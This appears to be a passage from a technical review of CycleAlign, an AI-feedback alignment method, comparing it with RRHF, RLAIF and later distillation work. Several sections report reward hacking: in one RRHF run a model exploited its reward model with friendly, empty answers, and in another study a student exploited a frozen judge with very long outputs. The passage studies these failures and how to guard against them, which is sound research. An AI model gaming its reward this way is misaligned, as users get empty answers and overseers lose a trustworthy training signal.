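Parts of CycleAlign's procedure already appear in the RRHF paper. Yuan and colleagues collected answers from ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca, had ChatGPT score them, and used RRHF's ranking loss to train a model called Wombat on the scored answers. On a test of 80 questions, Wombat scored 616 to Alpaca's 567. It also beat a version of Alpaca trained to copy ChatGPT's answers, by 612 to 574, but lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669. CycleAlign adds sampling during training and the feedback loop to this procedure.

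Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling from the improved model. They trained Alpaca on HH-RLHF with RRHF, used the trained model to write new answers, and trained again. The average reward rose slightly, from −1.02 after the first round to −0.96 after the second and −0.94 after the third. These scores come from a different reward model and are not comparable with CycleAlign's. When people compared answers from the first two rounds, they preferred the second round's in 10% of cases and called the rest ties.

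Sampling continuously raised the reward a lot but made the model much worse. In this version, the model being trained wrote the new answers, and the sampler received its latest weights every 32 updates. The reward rose to 0.34, well above the −1.24 that the same reward model gave to the human-preferred answers in the dataset. But perplexity, which here measures how unlikely the text is according to a separate language model, rose from 14.75 to 63.78. The model had learned to exploit the reward model. Yuan and colleagues read its answers and found friendly, empty text that thanked the user and offered more help without addressing the question. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the reward to −0.86 and perplexity to 19.76. That reward was still better than they got from PPO or one round of ordinary RRHF.

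### What might protect CycleAlign

CycleAlign samples even more often, generating new answers for every update, and it has no such penalty. It could plausibly have collapsed in the same way, but the results suggest it didn't. In the RRHF experiment, the same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the finished model, so exploiting it raised the final score. CycleAlign's evaluation model takes no part in the ranking, so answers that exploited only flaws in ChatGPT's rankings would not be expected to score well on it. The score rose during roughly the first half of training and then levelled off. GPT-4 and people also judged the answers to be at least as good as PRO's.

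Training on the order of answers instead of their scores is not enough to prevent collapse, because the RRHF run that collapsed also used only the order. An imitation loss is not enough by itself either. That run had one, and its rankings included two fixed answers from HH-RLHF, but once the reward model ranked the empty answers first, the imitation loss trained the model to copy them.

A better judge probably helps, because ChatGPT can detect that a string of thanks doesn't answer the question, though it may have subtler weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers. The training run is also short, which leaves the model less time to learn to exploit a flaw.

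The most effective protection would be to have the white-box model imitate an answer it didn't write. Song and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added the model's own samples to PRO's rankings, and the model easily overfitted the reward model that ranked them. They fixed this by never ranking a new sample first, so that the model always imitated an answer from the original set. Sampling then raised the score slightly, from 67.97 to 68.36, when that set included ChatGPT's answers. It lowered the score from 55.35 to 54.20 with only the original HH-RLHF pairs, and from 58.72 to 57.44 with Alpaca's answers added.

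If CycleAlign copies the better answer that ChatGPT writes in each iteration, it has this protection and a new target each time. If it instead copies the best of the white-box model's own three answers, it relies on ChatGPT never ranking empty or evasive text first. A new implementation that copies the model's own answers should track perplexity and answer length during training, which Hong and colleagues don't report, and add a drift penalty if they start to climb.

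## What the feedback loop adds, and the comparison with RLAIF

In most training on AI feedback, the judge's prompt stays fixed. CycleAlign lets the model being trained influence that prompt. The question is how much this improves on one-way feedback, for which RLAIF is the best-tested method.

### How RLAIF works

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google replaced the human labels in RLHF with labels from a language model, PaLM 2 Large. They gave the model a prompt and two answers, and instructed it to output "1" or "2" for the better answer. They used the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the label, so a close call could count as 60–40. To reduce the model's bias towards one position, they ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it in reinforcement learning to train a much smaller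 model, PaLM 2 Extra Small.

The reward model goes stale because it learns from answers written before training begins, and the answers of the model in training gradually move away from those. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating serves as the reward.

People then compared the trained models' answers. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

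| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF preferred to the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct RLAIF preferred to the baseline | 74% | 66% |

For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately. They called 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

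In the direct test on helpful dialogue, the judge and the student started as the same model, and training still produced a clear improvement. One-way feedback can therefore work even when the judge is no stronger than the student. This weakens the argument by Hong and colleagues that the judge's ability limits such training. A more accurate judge does help, however. When Lee and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the accuracy of their labels, the one with more accurate labels won significantly more comparisons.

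### CycleAlign and RLAIF side by side

| | RLAIF | Direct RLAIF | CycleAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | PaLM 2 Large | PaLM 2 Extra Small | ChatGPT |
| Judge's output | Preference between two answers | Score for one answer | Ranking of three answers, plus its own answer |
| Answers judged | Existing pairs, before training | New answers, during training | New answers, during training |
| Models to run locally, at least | Model in training, value model, reward model | Model in training, value model, judge | Model in training |
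| Requests to the judge | At least two per pair | One per new answer | 1,000 to 5,000 in total |
| Human comparison | With RLHF and the baseline | With the baseline and RLAIF | With PRO |

The feedback loop adds only the changing demonstrations. Direct RLAIF also uses fresh judgments, and CycleAlign needs less memory because it uses a ranking loss and a judge that runs on OpenAI's computers.

No published experiment appears to compare CycleAlign with RLAIF directly. The closest is a baseline in *TS-Align* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) that starts from Alpaca-7B. Alpaca generated two answers to each prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo chose one, and Alpaca was then trained on the pair with DPO. After two rounds of 30,000 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model to the original Alpaca in 57% of comparisons on harmless-base and 67% to 71% on the three helpfulness subsets. CycleAlign has no comparable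 figures, because Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 only to compare it with PRO.

CycleAlign needs far fewer requests than the 60,000 in that baseline, but this saves little money. At the $0.00046 per comparison that Zhang and colleagues report, 60,000 requests cost about $28 and 5,000 cost about $2. CycleAlign's requests are longer and would cost somewhat more each.

### The ablations

Hong and colleagues removed parts of CycleAlign and retrained Alpaca with the PRO loss each time. The scores come from the same OpenAssistant reward model as the main results. Ranking accuracy measures how closely ChatGPT's last ranking in each step matched that reward model's.

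| Version | Ranking accuracy | harmless-base | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 68.7% | 71.32 | 68.97 |
| No dynamic demonstrations, two fixed ones | 66.4% | 71.77 | 67.36 |
| No demonstrations at all | 63.6% | 71.96 | 66.88 |
| Dynamic demonstrations from ChatGPT's rankings only | 66.4% | 69.81 | 67.41 |
| Dynamic demonstrations from the white-box model's rankings only | 66.5% | 67.99 | 67.21 |
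| No cycle, 5,000 prompts used once | Not reported | 70.30 | 67.76 |

The full method has the highest total, 2.09 points above the version with no demonstrations. Feeding ChatGPT's own rankings back to it adds almost nothing over two fixed demonstrations (67.41 versus 67.36). The improvement appears only when the demonstrations are limited to what both models agree on, as Hong and colleagues predicted.

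The no-cycle version is the fairest test of one-way training. It was trained on five times as many prompts as the full method and probably received more updates, yet it scored 1.21 points lower. It also scored about the same as PRO, which reached 67.64 on Alpaca, so CycleAlign's lead over PRO in the reward scores depends almost entirely on the loop.

Demonstrations improve only the helpfulness scores. The full method scores 2.5 to 3.5 points higher than the version without demonstrations on each of the three helpfulness subsets, but 0.64 points lower on harmless-base. Every version with dynamic demonstrations also scores lower on harmless-base than the version with two fixed demonstrations. The reward model's harmless-base scores may be wrong, since people and GPT-4 contradicted them in the main comparison, but neither judged any of the ablated versions.

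### The limit on iterations

Hong and colleagues also varied the maximum number of iterations per step.

| Limit | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total score | 67.78 | 67.44 | 68.97 | 68.80 |

The score falls from one to three iterations, rises at five and dips slightly at seven, although the CycleAlign paper describes the scores as rising and then falling.

With a limit of one, each step ends before the loop can add a demonstration, so the run is one-way training on 1,000 prompts. It scores 67.78, almost the same as the no-cycle version with 5,000 prompts. This supports the claim that 1,000 prompts are enough, at least for one-way training. But the run with a limit of three, which uses the loop, scores lower than both.

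The evidence for the loop therefore comes mainly from the runs with limits of five and seven. Their scores are the two highest of the nine Alpaca versions and are close to each other, which makes pure luck less likely. But the drop at a limit of three is hard to explain unless scores vary between runs by at least a few tenths of a point or a short loop does harm. Hong and colleagues also chose the limit of five because it scored best, which tends to favour the full method over ablations that were not tuned this way.

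The CycleAlign paper reports only one run of each version. At seven hours per run, two more runs of all six versions in the ablation table would take only about 84 hours on one A100. Yuan and colleagues repeated their main RRHF run three times.

### Does ChatGPT become a better ranker?

Hong and colleagues claim that the loop improves ChatGPT as well as the white-box model. Their main evidence is that ChatGPT's ranking accuracy rose during steps that lasted three or four iterations.

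| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking accuracy | 43.09% | 48.95% | 57.51% | 64.64% |

Much of this rise could come from the stopping rule, which ends a step early once the two rankings match. In these steps, the models must have disagreed in the first two iterations and agreed in the last. Rankings are usually more accurate when two judges agree on them, even if neither judge has improved.

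Suppose again that ChatGPT orders a pair correctly 70% of the time and the white-box model 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. ChatGPT is then right on 78% of the pairs where they agree and 61% of the pairs where they disagree. Switching from pairs where they disagree to pairs where they agree would raise ChatGPT's measured accuracy by 17 points without any learning.

The stopping rule cannot similarly explain the rise of about six points from the first iteration to the second, because the models disagreed in both. This rise coincides with the first dynamic demonstration and is better evidence for the claim, but the answers also changed because the white-box model had been updated in between.

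The comparison between ablations has a similar problem. Each version trained its own white-box model, so ChatGPT ranked different answers in each. It's also unclear what "accuracy" means for a ranking of three answers. If it is the share of pairs in the right order, chance is 50%, and ChatGPT started these steps below that. If it is the share of rankings that are entirely right, chance is about 17%.

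Correctness here is measured against the evaluation reward model, not human judgment. When Zhang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model on HH-RLHF, it matched 60% of the human labels on harmless-base and 56% to 66% on the helpfulness subsets. Those labels are noisy, so even a good judge would fall well short of 100%. Still, ChatGPT could agree with this reward model a few points more often without agreeing more with people.

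A cleaner test would give ChatGPT a fixed set of answers with human labels and compare its rankings with and without demonstrations. Lee and colleagues did this for PaLM 2 Large, using hand-picked demonstrations. Adding two raised the model's agreement with human labels on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but lowered it on helpfulness from 67.8% to 66.8%. The drop is small enough to be chance, since each task had only three to four thousand comparisons. On summaries, they tried ten different demonstrations one at a time, and none beat the prompt without any. They suggest that the model may already understand helpfulness and summarization well enough for demonstrations to distract it.

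This is the opposite of CycleAlign's pattern, in which demonstrations help with helpfulness but not harmlessness. The two results can both be right, because CycleAlign's dynamic demonstrations concern the same prompt that ChatGPT is judging, while Lee and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of topics. The judges and measures also differ. But the RLAIF result shows that more examples don't reliably make a better judge, so we can't assume that they help in CycleAlign.

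Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first may be a simpler improvement. With the basic prompt and no examples, this raised PaLM 2 Large's agreement with people by 1.3 points on helpfulness and 1.2 on harmlessness. CycleAlign prompts ChatGPT for the ranking straight away.

### How reliable is the white-box model's ranking?

A model's probabilities may carry useful information. In their survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe evidence that pretrained models tend to give correct answers higher probability. They also report that training for helpfulness can weaken this link.

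Yuan and colleagues tested agreement with human preferences, which is different from correctness. They measured how often a model gave the human-preferred answer in HH-RLHF a higher p than the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 45.09% |
| Alpaca-7B | 45.13% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| The reward model used to train it | 68.49% |

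CycleAlign starts from the first two models, whose rankings were worse than guessing. If ChatGPT is right 70% of the time and mistakes are independent, keeping only the pairs where it agrees with a model that is right 45% of the time lowers accuracy to about 66%. Using a model that is right 61.75% of the time raises accuracy to 79%. These figures are only a rough guide to CycleAlign, because its white-box model ranks its own answers instead of pairs written by Anthropic's models.

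Hong and colleagues accept that the white-box model's rankings may do harm at first. They tracked ChatGPT's ranking accuracy over the 1,000 steps and the difference in reward between the answers it was ranking. A smaller difference should make ranking harder. Both fell early on, but accuracy later rose even though the difference kept shrinking. They conclude that the agreement rankings help over the whole run.

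The harm from early mistakes is limited because the demonstrations reset with each prompt. But we can't tell whether the demonstrations caused the later rise, because there is no matching curve for a run without them. The white-box model's style also changed during training, and ChatGPT's rankings may have matched the reward model's more closely on the new kind of answer.

Alpaca's gain under RRHF came from learning a reward model's rankings. Similarly, the white-box model later agrees with ChatGPT partly because it has learned ChatGPT's rankings. If it copied them perfectly, the filter would remove nothing, and the full method would be identical to the version that uses only ChatGPT's rankings. The full method scored 1.56 points higher than that version, so the white-box model's rankings probably still added something, unless the difference is noise.

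### The effect of copying ChatGPT's answers

None of the ablations removes ChatGPT's own answer. Hong and colleagues say even the no-cycle version asked ChatGPT for "a better response" along with each ranking. This makes it more likely that the white-box model learns to copy ChatGPT's answer instead of the best of its own three.

If so, the demonstrations could raise the final score without improving ChatGPT's rankings. ChatGPT writes its answer in the same reply as the ranking, after reading the demonstrations, so earlier answers to the same prompt might help it write a better one. Extra iterations also give the white-box model several ChatGPT answers to copy for a single prompt.

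Two more runs would separate these effects: one with only the imitation loss and one with only the ranking loss.

### What later methods kept

Later methods also train on the student's own answers, but the main ones leave the student's ranking out of the teacher's prompt. They account for changes in the student in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues use a small reward model to screen answers for a larger one. Alpaca writes 16 answers to each prompt, the small reward model picks the best and worst, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model re-ranks those two. Alpaca and the small reward model both train on the large model's ranking. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained Alpaca to the original 69.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.1% when the large reward model did all the scoring.

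The small reward model also learned the weakness of its teacher, the large model, which agreed with human labels on harmless-base only 39% of the time. Over two rounds, the small model's agreement with human labels fell from 57% to 49% on harmless-base, while it rose from 57% to 65% on helpful-base.

Two methods from 2025 keep updating a reward model as the student changes. *Online Knowledge Distillation with Reward Guidance* (Jia, 2025) adds a pair of answers in each round, one from the teacher and one from the current student, and always labels the teacher's as better. The student then trains against the least favourable reward model that still fits the pairs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trains a second model, called a discriminator, to score stored GPT-5-Chat answers above the student's new ones, while the student learns to raise its own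 score.

The second study shows why a judge may need to adapt. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With continued updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. This supports CycleAlign's aim of adapting the judge as the student changes, but Ye and colleagues adapt theirs by training a separate model, which needs no new requests to the teacher.

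In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether constant adaptation is necessary. They sample the student's answers once, before training, and use DPO to teach the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. *SODA* matched or beat the discriminator method in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster. It assumes that the teacher's answer is almost always better, which is reasonable when GPT-5-Chat teaches a small model but less so when the two models have similar ability.

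*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes a recent method, OVD, that still asks a closed teacher to score the student's answers throughout training, and notes that this is expensive. In OVD, the feedback goes from teacher to student.

The closest recent idea to CycleAlign's loop comes from Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*. They prove, for a simplified class of language models, that a student trained to match a biased teacher can have a lasting error even when the teacher is better than any possible student. Their remedy uses the student to help correct the teacher's judgments. At a random point in an answer, the method compares the teacher's next token with one from the student, completes the answer from one of them, and checks the result against a trusted score. It uses the outcome to adjust a separate copy of the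 teacher, which then trains the student.

In this method, the student provides alternatives, but the trusted score determines what the teacher's copy learns. CycleAlign has no such outside check, so an error that both models share goes into the prompt as a correct example. To add a check, a new version could put human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF in ChatGPT's prompt and test whether they work better than the agreement rankings.
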